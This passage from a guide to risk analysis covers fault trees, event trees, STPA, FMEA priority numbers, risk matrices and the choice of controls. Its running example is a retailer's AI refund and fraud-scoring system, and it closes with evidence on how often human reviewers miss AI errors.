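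Gates join the events in the tree. An AND gate means that every event below it must happen to cause the event above, while an OR gate means that any one of them is enough. Lunt's *fault tree analysis presentation* gives the example of a fire protection system that doesn't respond to a fire. Either the water system doesn't start or the detectors miss the fire, so an OR gate joins these two events. A dead pump or blocked nozzles would stop the water, so another OR gate joins those. If heat and smoke detectors back each other up, both have to fail for the fire to be missed, so an AND gate joins their failures.

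The main product of a fault tree is its list of minimal cut sets. A minimal cut set is a combination of events that together cause the top event, but would not if any one of them were left out. The fire system has three: failure of the pump, failure of the nozzles, and failure of both kinds of detector together. Short sets deserve attention because they need only a few failures to cause the top event.

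The retailer's tree looks like this:

- Reviewers refuse valid home-collection claims for a whole year (AND)
  - The delivery records are wrong (OR)
    - A: The delivery company renames a status code
    - B: Part of the file goes missing on the way
  - Nobody acts on the input check (OR)
    - C: The check has no rule for this kind of fault
    - X: The data engineer is away, and the warning stays unread
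  - Nobody acts on the monitoring (OR)
    - D: The jump in refusals is too small to trigger a warning
    - X: The data engineer is away, and the warning stays unread
  - E: Appeals fail to reveal the fault

If a plus sign stands for OR and a dot for AND, the top event T is:

T = (A + B) · (C + X) · (D + X) · E

X appears twice. When the engineer is away, both warnings go unread whatever else happens, so the expression becomes shorter:

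T = (A + B) · (X + C · D) · E

Multiplying this out gives four minimal cut sets: {A, X, E}, {B, X, E}, {A, C, D, E} and {B, C, D, E}. The two shorter sets reveal a common-cause failure, because one engineer's holiday (X) disables two of the three safeguards that the retailer thought were separate. The events in {A, X, E} are a renamed code, the holiday and an appeals team that trusts the delivery record, none of which is alarming in itself.

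A safeguard against E would do the most good, because E is in all four sets. An appeals process that always revealed the fault would block every route in the tree, but only after reviewers had refused some honest customers.

A fault tree covers a single top event and only the causes that the analyst considers realistic. This one doesn't cover the losses involving laptops or yen. The retailer would need a separate tree for each of those, so it makes sense to draw trees only for the worst rows.

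### Working forwards with an event tree

An event tree starts with a fault and branches at each safeguard according to whether it works. In this example, which uses invented figures, the delivery feed goes wrong twice a year, and renamed codes cause a quarter of those faults. The input check misses 20% of the bad files, monitoring misses 30% of the faults that get past the check, and appeals miss half of the faults that remain.

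| Outcome | Calculation | Times a year | Valid claims refused each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The input check catches the fault | 2 × 0.8 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Monitoring catches it after three days | 2 × 0.2 × 0.7 | 0.28 | 50 |
| Appeals reveal it after a month | 2 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5 | 0.06 | 500 |
| Nobody notices for a year | 2 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5 | 0.06 | 6,000 |

The worst outcome happens 0.06 times a year, or about once in 17 years, and the chance of at least one such failure in the next five years is about 26%. On average, bad feeds would cause the retailer to wrongly refuse about 404 claims a year, and the worst outcome, in the last row, would account for 360 of them.

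Several of these figures would be guesses. The retailer could count bad feeds in its records, but those include only the ones somebody noticed. It could measure the input check fairly well by running 50 deliberately damaged files through it. To test monitoring, it could replay an old month with the wrong codes and see whether the program sends a warning, but that wouldn't show whether a busy engineer would act on it. The figure for appeals would be almost entirely a guess, because it depends on how many people will argue over $40 and whether the staff who hear the appeals look beyond the delivery record.

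When data are missing, Touzet and colleagues recommend training a varied panel of experts to estimate probabilities, then asking for their estimates. They also describe Monte Carlo simulation, in which the analyst replaces each single figure with a range and a computer calculates the result for thousands of combinations. The range of results can be very wide. Halving all four of the retailer's figures would make the worst outcome happen about once in 267 years, while doubling them would make it happen about once a year.

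The multiplication also hides an assumption. The 0.3 has to be the chance that monitoring misses a fault *that the input check has already missed*, and the fault tree gives a reason to expect this to be higher than monitoring's ordinary failure rate. Suppose the data engineer is away on 10% of days, and each safeguard's overall failure rate includes those days. When the engineer is at work, the check then fails about 11% of the time and monitoring about 22%. The chance that both fail is:

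0.1 + 0.9 × 0.11 × 0.22 ≈ 0.12

This is double the 0.06 from multiplying 0.2 by 0.3, so the year-long failure happens about once in eight years, not once in 17. If a deputy reads the warnings whenever the engineer is away, it happens about once in 40 years. Naming a deputy would help the retailer more than months of work on a better estimate for appeals.

Such estimates can be very wrong. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a manufacturer that expected the cells in its aircraft batteries to vent once in 10 million flight hours. In 2013, two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks. The aircraft had a system for clearing smoke, but the battery malfunction also shut down the unit that powered this system.

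People who learn from their failures cause a similar problem. Touzet and colleagues give the example of a phishing attacker who, after 100 failed attempts, will design the next one differently. A fraud ring would do the same, so the retailer should not assume that each false claim is independent of earlier ones and equally likely to succeed.

A bow-tie diagram joins the two kinds of tree around a central event. For the retailer, the central event could be "the model scores claims using wrong delivery records", which happens 0.4 times a year on the figures above. The fault tree goes on the left, with the renamed code, the missing data and the input check that should stop them. The event tree goes on the right, with monitoring, appeals and the possible outcomes. The diagram fits on one page, which makes it useful for explaining the failure to the board. But it makes the safeguards look independent,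 so somebody has to mark the ones that depend on the same engineer.

### When nothing has broken

Some losses happen even though every part works as its designers intended. Leveson and Thomas describe the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, whose software had to shut off the descent engines on landing. Engineers knew that sensors in the legs would give a false signal when the legs unfolded, but nobody had included this in the software's requirements. The software treated the signal as a landing and shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface. In a less serious case, a car rental company in Washington state fitted an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with its engine off. When the cars travelled on a ferry, they all disabled themselves, and the ferry service stopped until tow trucks could drag them off.

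System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson has developed since 2004, is a four-step method for finding such failures. It treats safety as keeping a system within limits, so the analyst studies the commands that people and machines give and the information they base those commands on.

**Step 1: define the losses and hazards.** The retailer's leaders have already chosen the losses. Leveson and Thomas use "hazard" more narrowly than usual, to mean a state of the whole system that should never occur and that would lead to a loss in bad enough conditions. Paying for goods that the customer has kept would be a hazard, and so would withholding refunds that the retailer owes. The power to send money without a person checking wouldn't be, because the payment software needs it every day. The team then turns each hazard into a rule, such as "the retailer must not pay for goods that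 the customer has kept". Leveson and Thomas suggest listing no more than about ten hazards, and advise against the word "unsafe" because it doesn't specify the danger.

**Step 2: draw the control structure.** This is a diagram of the commands that pass down through the system and the feedback that comes back up. For the scoring model, its main contents would be:

| Controller | Command | Feedback |
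|---|---|---|
| Data team | Retrain the model each month | Past claims, which count as honest unless a reviewer refused them |
| Shift manager | Raise or lower the cut-off for review | The length of the review queue |
| Payment software | Pay a claim or hold it for review | The fraud score |
| Reviewer | Pay or refuse a held claim | The score, the delivery record and the customer's messages |

Sometimes the drawing alone reveals a flaw. The quarterly stock count is the retailer's only evidence of false claims that it paid without a review. The count goes to the finance department, which can't change the cut-off or the model, and is never seen by the shift manager and the data team, who can.

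**Step 3 is to find the unsafe control actions.** An unsafe control action is a command, or a missing command, that leads to a hazard in a particular situation. There are four kinds. The examples all concern the shift manager's command to raise the cut-off, which reduces the number of claims that need a review.

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives the command | The manager leaves the cut-off alone while honest customers wait six weeks for refunds |
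| Somebody gives it and it causes the hazard | The manager raises the cut-off while a fraud ring is active |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The manager raises it the day before the data team releases a model that gives lower scores |
| It lasts too long or stops too soon | The manager leaves it raised after the January queue has cleared |

Leveson and Thomas call STPA a worst-case method. The team keeps an unsafe command on the list even if a safeguard exists, because the safeguard might not work. Leveson and Thomas also say that the four kinds cover every way a command can be unsafe. That may be so, but the number of possible situations is unlimited, and someone still has to think of specific ones, such as the fraud ring.

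In **step 4**, the team asks why a sensible person or a working program would give each unsafe command. The cause may be a broken part, a bad rule, a conflicting order, or a wrong picture of the situation because feedback is missing, late or misleading. The team also asks how a sound command could have no effect. For example, the manager might lower the cut-off while the payment software keeps using the old setting until someone restarts it. Beginners often get stuck here. In *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, Thomas (2025) proposes a more formal procedure to guide them and show gaps in their scenarios.

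For the retailer, step 4 might produce this scenario. In January the queue gets too long, and the shift manager raises the cut-off from 70 to 85, as company procedure allows. The payment software pays every claim that scores below 85, as designed. These include 400 false claims averaging $150, which cost the retailer $60,000. No reviewer has refused these claims, so they go into the records as honest. At the end of the month the data team retrains the model on those records, and it learns to give similar claims lower scores.

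In February the manager puts the cut-off back to 70. The queue stays short, which looks like good news, but the false claims now score below 70, so the software keeps paying them. If the fraud continues at the same rate, the loss reaches $720,000 in a year. After the premortem, the team had rated the raised cut-off at level 2, as a single month's loss, but the full loop makes it level 3.

No part has broken. The manager followed the procedure, the software applied the cut-off, and the model learned the patterns in its training records. The model's measured accuracy might even improve, because the data team would test it against the same mistaken records. But the system gives no one a way to find out whether a claim it paid without review was false. The retailer could fix this by inspecting a random sample of those returns and sending the results to the manager and the data team.

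A careful FMEA team might have found part of this under "training data", but would have been less likely to connect it to a queue in January, because the cut-off and the training data would be on different rows. A fault tree would have trouble too, because it has no loops and the analyst has to cut any that exist in the real system.

### How the methods compare

Leveson and Thomas, who developed and teach STPA, write that in every comparison it found all the causes that older methods found and many more, and that it cost much less. Two independent studies do not support these claims.

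*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) applied both methods to the same car safety system, which warns the driver of a collision and brakes if the driver doesn't respond. FMEA found 21 hazards, 8 of which STPA missed, and STPA found 22, 11 of which FMEA missed. The two methods did about equally well on software errors, which are supposed to be STPA's strength, but STPA gave more detailed causes, especially for signals that arrive late or not at all. Neither method found any human errors, perhaps because the system involves so little human input. That limited human role also makes the comparison a poor test for a refund system with many managers and reviewers.

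The other study, *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015), divided 21 students into three groups and had each group use fault trees, FMEA and STPA on three different systems: train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning. STPA produced 44% of the software safety requirements the groups wrote, FMEA 33% and fault trees 23%. STPA also took the longest, at an average of 116 minutes, compared with 94 for FMEA and 88 for fault trees.

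The percentages add up to 100, so they measure how much each method produced relative to the others, not how complete its list was. The evidence for each method comes from only three group reports, all written by students with little experience of safety analysis. The result still favours STPA for finding software requirements, but it contradicts the claim that STPA saves time.

The extra work grows quickly on a larger system. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) calculate in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* that a system with five components and 20 commands can produce 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios. They have a language model draft these for an engineer to accept or reject. The retailer could instead limit the analysis to the commands that move money or accuse a customer of fraud.

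Some hazards in machine learning systems arise during training. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) reports that ordinary STPA found only some of the hazards identified when the analysis also covered development and the finer workings of the model. The broader analysis was more complex and took longer. The retailer's scenario supports using it, because leaving the data team off the diagram would have hidden the loop. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applied STPA to a published safety argument for a frontier AI system and found causes that unstructured analysis may miss.

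| Method | Question | Effort | Typical blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMEA | How could each part fail, and what would follow? | High, because every part needs rows | Combinations of failures |
| Fault tree | What combinations of events could cause this loss? | Moderate, but each loss needs its own tree | Feedback loops, and causes the analyst dismisses |
| Event tree | If this goes wrong, how far could the harm spread? | Low for a few safeguards | Triggering events that nobody listed, and links between safeguards |
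| Bow-tie | Which safeguards stand between the causes and the outcomes? | Low once the trees exist | Safeguards that look separate but aren't |
| STPA | Which commands could do harm, even if every part works? | High, because each command can produce many scenarios | Physical links, such as two programs on one server |

The retailer doesn't need to use all five on every severe row. An event tree suits the home-collection failure because its safeguards act one after another. If two safeguards might share a weakness, the team can add a fault tree. STPA is worth the time where people and software keep reacting to each other, as they do with the cut-off.

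STPA does not give the retailer a probability for any of its scenarios, and Leveson and Thomas don't think it should. Traditional methods assume that failures occur at random, as they roughly do when a valve wears out. Software doesn't wear out, and a shift manager who raises the cut-off has a reason for doing it. On Kaplan and Garrick's view, the retailer could still give a probability that the manager will do this next January. Last year's queue would be decent evidence. But the team would have very little evidence for most scenarios in a list of 320, and it would still have to decide which ones to deal with first.

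## Ranking failures when the worst are rare

The refund team now has a 60-row worksheet and several traced scenarios, and it can't work on all of them at once. Most teams that use FMEA rank failures by risk priority number (RPN), which is the severity, occurrence and detection ratings multiplied together. On the ten-point scales common in car making, the RPN runs from 1 to 1,000. They start with the highest number and work down until they run out of time or money, so they may never get to a failure with a low number.

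### How a score can bury the worst case

Suppose a team uses ten-point scales to rate two failures in the refund system. In the heater failure, reports of smoking heaters never reach the product safety staff. Somebody could die, so severity is 10. Few products are dangerous and staff catch most such reports, so occurrence is 2 and detection is 3. In the late-refund failure, customers wait an extra week for their money, so severity is 4, with occurrence at 6 and detection at 5.

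Heater: 10 × 2 × 3 = 60

Late refunds: 4 × 6 × 5 = 120

The late refunds come first, with twice the score.

Something similar happens on the retailer's worksheet, which uses five-point scales. The laptop fraud scores 100 and the home-collection failure 80. The yen failure ranks last of the three at 75, although it is the only one with the top severity rating. If the team had given it a 1 for occurrence because the currency program had a clean record, it would score 25, below the 40 for reviewers who refuse $40 claims based on the fraud score alone.

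Multiplying the ratings is unsound because they are ordinal, meaning they show only order. A runner who finishes fourth hasn't necessarily taken twice as long as the one who finishes second. In *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers*, the statistician Donald Wheeler (2011) explains that multiplication needs a scale with equal steps and a true zero, such as dollars. On the retailer's occurrence scale, going from 1 to 2 can mean a failure is ten times as likely, but it only doubles the RPN.

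The ranking also depends on which numbers a team chooses for its severity levels. If the retailer numbered its top severity level 10 instead of 5, the levels would still be in the same order, but the yen failure would score 150 and move from last to first.

Very different failures can also get the same score. Wheeler counts only 120 different RPNs among the 1,000 possible combinations of three ten-point ratings. Fifteen combinations score 360, including one for a dangerous fault that occurs without warning in about one vehicle in three and one for an equally common flaw in fit and finish. *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* (2005) adds that the effect of a small change in one rating depends on the other two. Raising severity by one point adds 1 to the RPN when the other ratings are both 1, and 100 when they are both 10.

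### Action Priority

In 2019 the American and German car industry associations, AIAG and VDA, published a joint handbook that replaced the RPN with a lookup table called Action Priority. Gray (2019) explains in *AIAG & VDA FMEA Handbook* that the table gives the most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection. The team looks up its three ratings and reads off a priority of High, Medium or Low. A High-priority failure needs either a new safeguard or a written case that the existing ones are enough. A Medium-priority failure should have one or the other, and a Low-priority failure needs neither.

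Action Priority works well for some ties. *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority* (Barsalou, 2022) compares a failure rated 10 for severity, 6 for occurrence and 2 for detection with one rated 2, 6 and 10. Both have an RPN of 120, but Action Priority rates the life-threatening one High and the barely noticeable one Low. Barsalou also simulated 10,000 sets of ratings. Of the 3,199 rated High, 249 had an RPN under 100, so a team that acted only on RPNs of 100 or more would have skipped them. The ratings were random, so the share on a real worksheet could be quite different.

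But Action Priority still ranks the heater failure below the late refunds. In the matrix that Barsalou prints, the heater failure's ratings of 10, 2 and 3 come out Low, and the late refunds' ratings of 4, 6 and 5 come out Medium. The heater failure would be Medium with a detection rating of 5 or 6, and High with 7 or above.

A failure with an occurrence rating of 1 is always rated Low, even if it could kill someone and nobody would catch it. That is reasonable if a 1 means the cause can't happen, but dangerous if the team gives a 1 to anything that hasn't happened yet.

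### Risk matrices

Boards are more likely to see a risk matrix, a grid of likelihood against severity, usually coloured from green to red. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, found little rigorous research on whether these grids improve decisions, and so examined their mathematics. A typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share, perhaps less than 10%, of randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

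Part of the problem is that each cell covers a wide range of probabilities and losses. On the retailer's scales, a 1% chance of losing $100,000 falls in the same cell as a 9% chance of losing $900,000, though the expected losses are $1,000 and $81,000.

A matrix can also get the order wrong. Take a simple one that divides likelihood at 50% and loss at $500,000:

| Risk | Likelihood | Severity | Rating | Expected loss |
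|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% chance of losing $350,000 | Low | Low | Low | $140,000 |
| 10% chance of losing $650,000 | Low | High | Medium | $65,000 |
| 70% chance of losing $50,000 | High | Low | Medium | $35,000 |

The largest expected loss has the lowest rating. A manager who ranked each pair of risks by coin toss would do better on average. Cox found that matrices can be "worse than useless" in this way when more severe risks tend to be less frequent. This pattern is common, according to the blog Eight to Late (2009), and the retailer's risks fit it, since refunds are late every week and a fire may happen once in a lifetime.

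Cox also objected that people have to guess how a failure will turn out before they can rate it, so two people may give the same risk opposite ratings. One may assume that somebody notices the double payments on Monday, and the other that nobody does until the end of the month. Cox's other objection was that the categories are a poor basis for dividing a budget, because a red square doesn't show what a safeguard would cost or how much risk it would remove.

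### Averages and the losses that end a company

The retailer could drop the ratings and multiply actual probabilities by dollar losses. The arithmetic is valid, but as the double payments showed, it can make a ruinous loss look like a routine cost. Suppose organised refund fraud has a 0.5 chance each year of costing $200,000, and a fatal heater fire has a 0.001 chance of costing $80 million in damages.

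Fraud: 0.5 × $200,000 = $100,000

Fire: 0.001 × $80,000,000 = $80,000

The fraud ranks first by expected loss, although the retailer could pay for it out of its $3 million reserve, while the fire would bankrupt the company. An expected loss is an average over a very large number of years, but a company that goes bankrupt in the fourth year has no later years to average over. An insurer covering thousands of unconnected retailers could reasonably worry more about the fraud.

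Banks have the same difficulty with trading losses, and they use two measures of the far end of the curve. The 99% value at risk is the smallest amount that has at least a 99% chance of covering the loss. The 99% expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst 1% of outcomes. Suppose that in a given year the retailer has a 99% chance of losing nothing, a 0.9% chance of losing $1 million and a 0.1% chance of losing $80 million. Its value at risk is zero, because there is a 99% chance of no loss at all. Its expected shortfall is:

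(0.9% × $1 million + 0.1% × $80 million) ÷ 1% = $8.9 million

If the fire cost $800 million, the value at risk would still be zero, but the expected shortfall would rise to $80.9 million. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, chose expected shortfall over value at risk in the rules for trading losses it finalised in 2019.

Expected shortfall depends heavily on the numbers people know least about. If the chance of the fire is really 0.2% and the chance of the $1 million loss is 0.8%, expected shortfall is $16.8 million. It is also measured in money, so the retailer must either put a price on a death or leave deaths out.

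### Putting the worst first

A simpler remedy is to rank by severity and use the other ratings only to break ties. Wheeler suggests writing the three ratings side by side as a three-digit code instead of multiplying them. Wheeler also recommends five-point scales, which the retailer already uses.

| Failure | RPN | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds in yen go out as dollars | 75 | 535 |
| Laptop fraud | 100 | 455 |
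| Reviewers refuse valid home-collection claims | 80 | 445 |
| Reviewers refuse claims because of the score alone | 40 | 254 |
| Scores arrive on the wrong scale | 8 | 142 |

The yen failure now ranks first. This method has an obvious drawback, which one of Wheeler's readers raised by asking whether a failure coded 811 is really worse than one coded 799. On the retailer's scales, an almost impossible disaster that staff would nearly always catch (coded 511) ranks above a laptop fraud that is almost certain to happen this year.

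Hard limits, such as the board's limit on level 5 losses, avoid that problem because they don't rank anything. A system that breaks the limit doesn't run, however good its other results are. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, cite the American aviation regulator's requirement that failures that would prevent a safe landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying.

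Some limits don't involve probability. Touzet and colleagues looked at nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and found that all five combine firm guarantees against unacceptable events with probability estimates for everything else. They doubt that anyone can yet give such guarantees for an advanced AI model. But the retailer can often get a guarantee from another part of the system. It can't prove that its refund agent will never try to pay out $1 million in a day, but the daily cap in the payment software would stop the payout.

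Reverse stress testing finds the outcomes that need such limits. In a normal stress test, a bank picks a bad event, such as a fall in house prices, and calculates what it would lose. In a reverse stress test, the bank assumes it has failed and works out what could have caused the failure. British regulators began requiring reverse stress tests after the 2008 financial crisis. The method resembles a fault tree with bankruptcy as the top event, but it starts from the bank's accounts.

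For the retailer, failure means losing its $3 million reserve. Double payments waste about $133,000 a day, so without a daily cap they would use up the reserve in 23 days. The yen failure would take 25 days and the laptop fraud more than eight months, though the quarterly stock count should reveal the fraud long before then. The team learns from this exercise that the monthly check of the bank statement can come too late for both fast failures. A weekly check would keep either loss under $1 million. The team could have worked this out from its worksheet, but the two failures are on different rows and have different causes, so nobody had a reason to compare them.

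A reverse stress test doesn't show how likely its scenarios are. It also misses harms that don't show up in the retailer's accounts, so the retailer should repeat the test starting from a customer's death, and again starting from thousands of people losing access to credit.

### Getting probabilities from people

Hard limits need probabilities, and for rare failures these mostly come from expert judgement. Murray and colleagues, who estimate the harm from AI-assisted cyberattacks, use a procedure called the IDEA protocol, which stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. At the retailer it could go like this:

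1. The head of risk writes a question with a clear answer, such as "Will we overpay foreign refunds by more than $1 million next year?"
2. Each expert studies the evidence and privately writes down a best estimate, a low one and a high one, with reasons.
3. The group sees all the estimates without names and discusses why they differ.
4. Each expert privately revises the estimates, and the head of risk combines them.

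Some quantities are too hard to estimate all at once. Murray and colleagues break the risk of an attack into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. They also estimate the risk without AI first, then how much AI adds. Starting with the risk without AI suits the retailer, which has years of records on what fraud cost when clerks decided every claim.

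As with the FMEA ratings, the record should keep every expert's answer, not just an average. For the yen failure, suppose the engineer who maintains the currency program puts the chance at 0.1% a year, the finance manager at 3% and an outside payments specialist at 8%. The average is 3.7%, which none of them believes. Even the engineer's figure would use up the board's whole allowance for level 5 losses, so the company can act without settling who is right. It should also record the date, the evidence each person used and what would change their mind, so that somebody can later check the estimates against events.

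*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes that one group write detailed stories of AI catastrophes, including how each could have been stopped, and that independent insurance underwriters then estimate the probability and cost of each story. American terrorism insurers already do part of this. For one government exercise, they had to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta at 11 o'clock on a particular Tuesday.

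Carpenter and colleagues expect the process to reveal unprecedented dangers and restrain exaggerated fears, since a story has to hold up under an underwriter's questions. They support this with a mathematical model, not a trial. Keeping the groups apart is still a sensible precaution, because someone who has spent a week writing about a fire will probably find it easy to believe in.

### Does worst-case ranking lead people astray?

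In *Probability Neglect*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002) argues that people thinking about a frightening outcome give too little attention to its likelihood. In one experiment he describes, people said how much they would pay to avoid a $20 penalty. The median was $1 when the chance of the penalty was 1%, and $18 when it was 99%. For a painful electric shock, the same increase in risk raised the median only from $7 to $10.

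Sunstein then asked 83 law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from drinking water. When the risk was ten times as high, the average offer rose by 173% if the question described the cancer plainly, and by 81% if it described it in gruesome detail. The difference between the two increases wasn't statistically significant, so the result is only suggestive. Studies of public outrage suggest a similar pattern. In one comparison, people were much more upset about nuclear waste than about radon, a natural radioactive gas, and this had almost as large an effect as a 4,000-fold difference in risk.

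This is awkward for the refund team, which has just spent weeks imagining fires and frauds. If it ranks failures by severity first, it could spend most of its time on the most vivid story while the agent goes on wrongly refusing 1,000 customers a month. People also make the opposite mistake and treat small risks as zero. Sunstein cites a study in which 90% of people said they wouldn't wear a seat belt when they heard how small the chance of death was on a single trip. Putting a probability on the worksheet may not be enough, then. Sunstein reports that comparisons with familiar risks reduce the effect of outrage, but only somewhat.

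Avoiding the worst case can also mean giving up benefits. Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls it generally "a terrible idea" for regulation, with exceptions, such as when the worst case is very bad and not improbable. *‘We simply do not know’* applies the point to AI, where eliminating every worst case would also eliminate large gains in health, safety and money. If the refund agent would save the retailer $1.2 million a year and pay honest customers two days sooner, cancelling it would forgo those benefits for certain, and the clerks who would do the work instead could also fail badly.

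In *Worst Cases* (2005), the sociologist Lee Clarke argues that it is not irrational to worry about improbable disasters. He proposes "possibilistic thinking", which emphasises consequences over probabilities. In *An Interview with Lee Clarke*, he gives the example of life insurance. Buyers don't expect to die today, but most people would call a parent without it irresponsible. Clarke also points out that the flooding of New Orleans in 2005 had been predicted and that engineers knew how to prevent it.

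The insurance example also supports Sunstein, because the insurer sets the policy's price by probability. His view and Clarke's are fairly close. Clarke wants to balance probability rather than abandon it, and *Possibilistic thinking* defends worst-case thinking as a complement to probability, on the grounds that large disasters are too few to form a meaningful distribution. Sunstein accepts that people might do well to focus on the worst case when they can't assign probabilities at all. An article in Lawfare argues that AI is a prime example of a technology that calls for maximin regulation.

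So a good deal depends on how often a company really cannot estimate a probability. *‘We simply do not know’* sets out the conditions under which the philosopher John Rawls thought maximin made sense: nobody can assign reliable probabilities, the worst outcome is unacceptable, and the person choosing cares little about the gains they would give up. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner adds that the threat must be credible. Cancelling the refund agent fails the condition about gains. A $180,000 daily cap on refunds comes much closer to meeting it, because the retailer loses almost nothing by having one.

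Even a rough range is often enough for a decision. *‘We simply do not know’* recommends breakeven analysis, which asks how likely a harm would have to be for a safeguard to pay for itself. Suppose that a filter which sends every message about smoke or burning to the safety staff would prevent the $80 million fire and costs $8,000 a year:

$8,000 ÷ $80,000,000 = 1 in 10,000

The filter is worth buying at either figure, even if the experts can't choose between 1 in 500 and 1 in 5,000. Expected loss therefore justifies the filter, even though the fire ranked below the fraud on the same measure. Many protections against terrible outcomes are cheap, and a company that looks only at the size of each risk can miss them.

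### A rule for the refund team

The retailer can use severity to decide what must get attention, and probability to decide how much. One workable version has four steps:

1. Set aside any failure that has no credible path to harm, and record which step is missing.
2. Add up the experts' high estimates for all the level 5 failures. If the total is over the board's limit of 1 in 1,000 a year, work on these first, and launch nothing that would add to it.
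3. Take the level 4 failures next, starting with the most likely.
4. Give levels 1 to 3 a fixed share of the budget, perhaps 40%. Within it, choose the safeguards that prevent the most expected harm for their cost, counting dollars for money and people for injuries and rights.

Step 2 adds up the probabilities because the board limited the chance of *any* level 5 loss. Three failures with a 1 in 2,000 chance each would meet the limit separately, but the chance that at least one of them happens is about 1 in 670. Step 4 can use averages because the retailer will survive these losses long enough for its actual losses to approach the average.

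On the current worksheet, the yen failure comes first because its high estimate of 8% is 80 times the limit. Postponing the scoring model would not help, because the currency program is already running. The laptop fraud and the home collections come next. Fixing reviewers' excessive trust in the score, which costs customers up to $57,600 a year, will probably get money before fixing the $5,000 mix-up over score formats.

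The rule has drawbacks. A loss of $3.1 million gets far more attention than one of $2.9 million, which gives people a reason to argue a failure down to level 4. Using high estimates gives the most anxious expert a lot of influence, and five level 5 failures could stop a launch even if everyone's best estimates were tiny. The team will also spend time on disasters that were never going to happen, so some customers will wait longer for their refunds.

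Another problem is that a failure can stay at the top level even after the team has made it much rarer. Barsalou notes that better prevention or detection usually leaves the severity rating unchanged, because the failure does the same damage when it occurs. If the retailer makes the heater failure ten times rarer, a fire can still kill someone, so the failure remains at level 5 and counts towards the limit every year. The yen failure can leave the top level. If finance staff checked the bank account every day, they would stop it after about $120,000, which is a level 3 loss.

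## Choosing controls and checking that they keep working

Checking the bank account every day would cut the loss from the yen failure to about $120,000, but the retailer would still lose that money before anyone noticed. It has better options. MIL-STD-882E, the American military standard for system safety, ranks the ways of dealing with a hazard from most to least effective. According to AcqNotes' *Element 4 identify and document risk mitigation measures*, engineers should always try to eliminate the hazard first and, if they can't, reduce the risk as far as cost, schedule and performance allow.

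### From removing the hazard to getting the money back

For an AI system, a workable order is to remove the hazard, prevent the failure, detect it, limit the damage and, as a last resort, recover. The table applies this order to the yen failure, again with invented figures.

| Kind of control | Example | What speaks for it | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove | The retailer reverses the customer's original card payment and deletes the currency program | Nobody has to remember or maintain anything | The program is gone, and no refund can reach it by another route |
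| Prevent | The payment software rejects any refund worth more than the purchase | It stops the first bad payment | The software rejects all of 100 deliberately wrong refunds |
| Detect | Finance staff check the bank account every day | It can reveal faults that nobody predicted | Staff find the false entries that a colleague has planted |
| Limit | The account for foreign refunds never holds more than $10,000 | It works whatever the cause | In a test, payments stop when the account is empty |
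| Recover | Staff ask customers to return overpayments | It still helps after everything else has failed | Records show what share of past overpayments came back |

The 100 wrong refunds are worth the trouble because a careless programmer might make the software compare only the numbers and not the currencies, which would allow a refund of $6,000 on a purchase of ¥6,000.

Removing a hazard can also create a new one. Some customers' cards will have expired, so staff would have to pay those refunds by hand, and somebody could enter dollars instead of yen. The retailer should therefore also keep the $10,000 limit. It generally makes sense to choose the highest control on the list that the company can afford, then add a lower one that would still work if the first failed.

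Hospital investigators use a similar ranking, adapted from one by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?* describes engineering controls as strong because they depend less on what people do, standard procedures as medium, and training as weak. This ranking reflects likely effectiveness, and there is less evidence for AI. Pan and colleagues consider controls on an agent's information, memory and actions sound engineering, but note that nobody has yet measured their effect on failures in real use.

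A written policy is one of the weaker controls. The retailer could tell its reviewers never to refuse a claim because of the fraud score alone, but the software would still let them. To test the policy, a manager could slip 50 honest claims with artificially high scores into the queue and count the refusals before they go out.

### How well people catch AI errors

Many companies would put a human reviewer much higher on the list, even though people miss a lot of errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey of 86 AI agent systems in use, 74% of which relied mainly on people to evaluate the results.

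The closest evidence on how well the retailer's staff would catch errors in the assistant's drafts comes from doctors who checked AI-drafted replies to patients. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal* reports that the doctors missed, on average, two-thirds of the drafts with errors. If the assistant put a stranger's address in three drafts a month and staff missed the same share, two would still reach customers.

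Expertise only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust. When later suggestions were wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. The product did not exist, and 12 of the last 40 suggestions were wrong, so these figures don't predict what would happen with a real system.

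Explanations may not protect people from an AI system's errors. *From model failure to system harm* describes a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which a biased AI system reduced diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and image-based explanations gave no significant protection. Small errors are especially easy to miss. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who checked AI ratings of teaching videos caught 55% of the largest planted errors but only 29% of the smallest.

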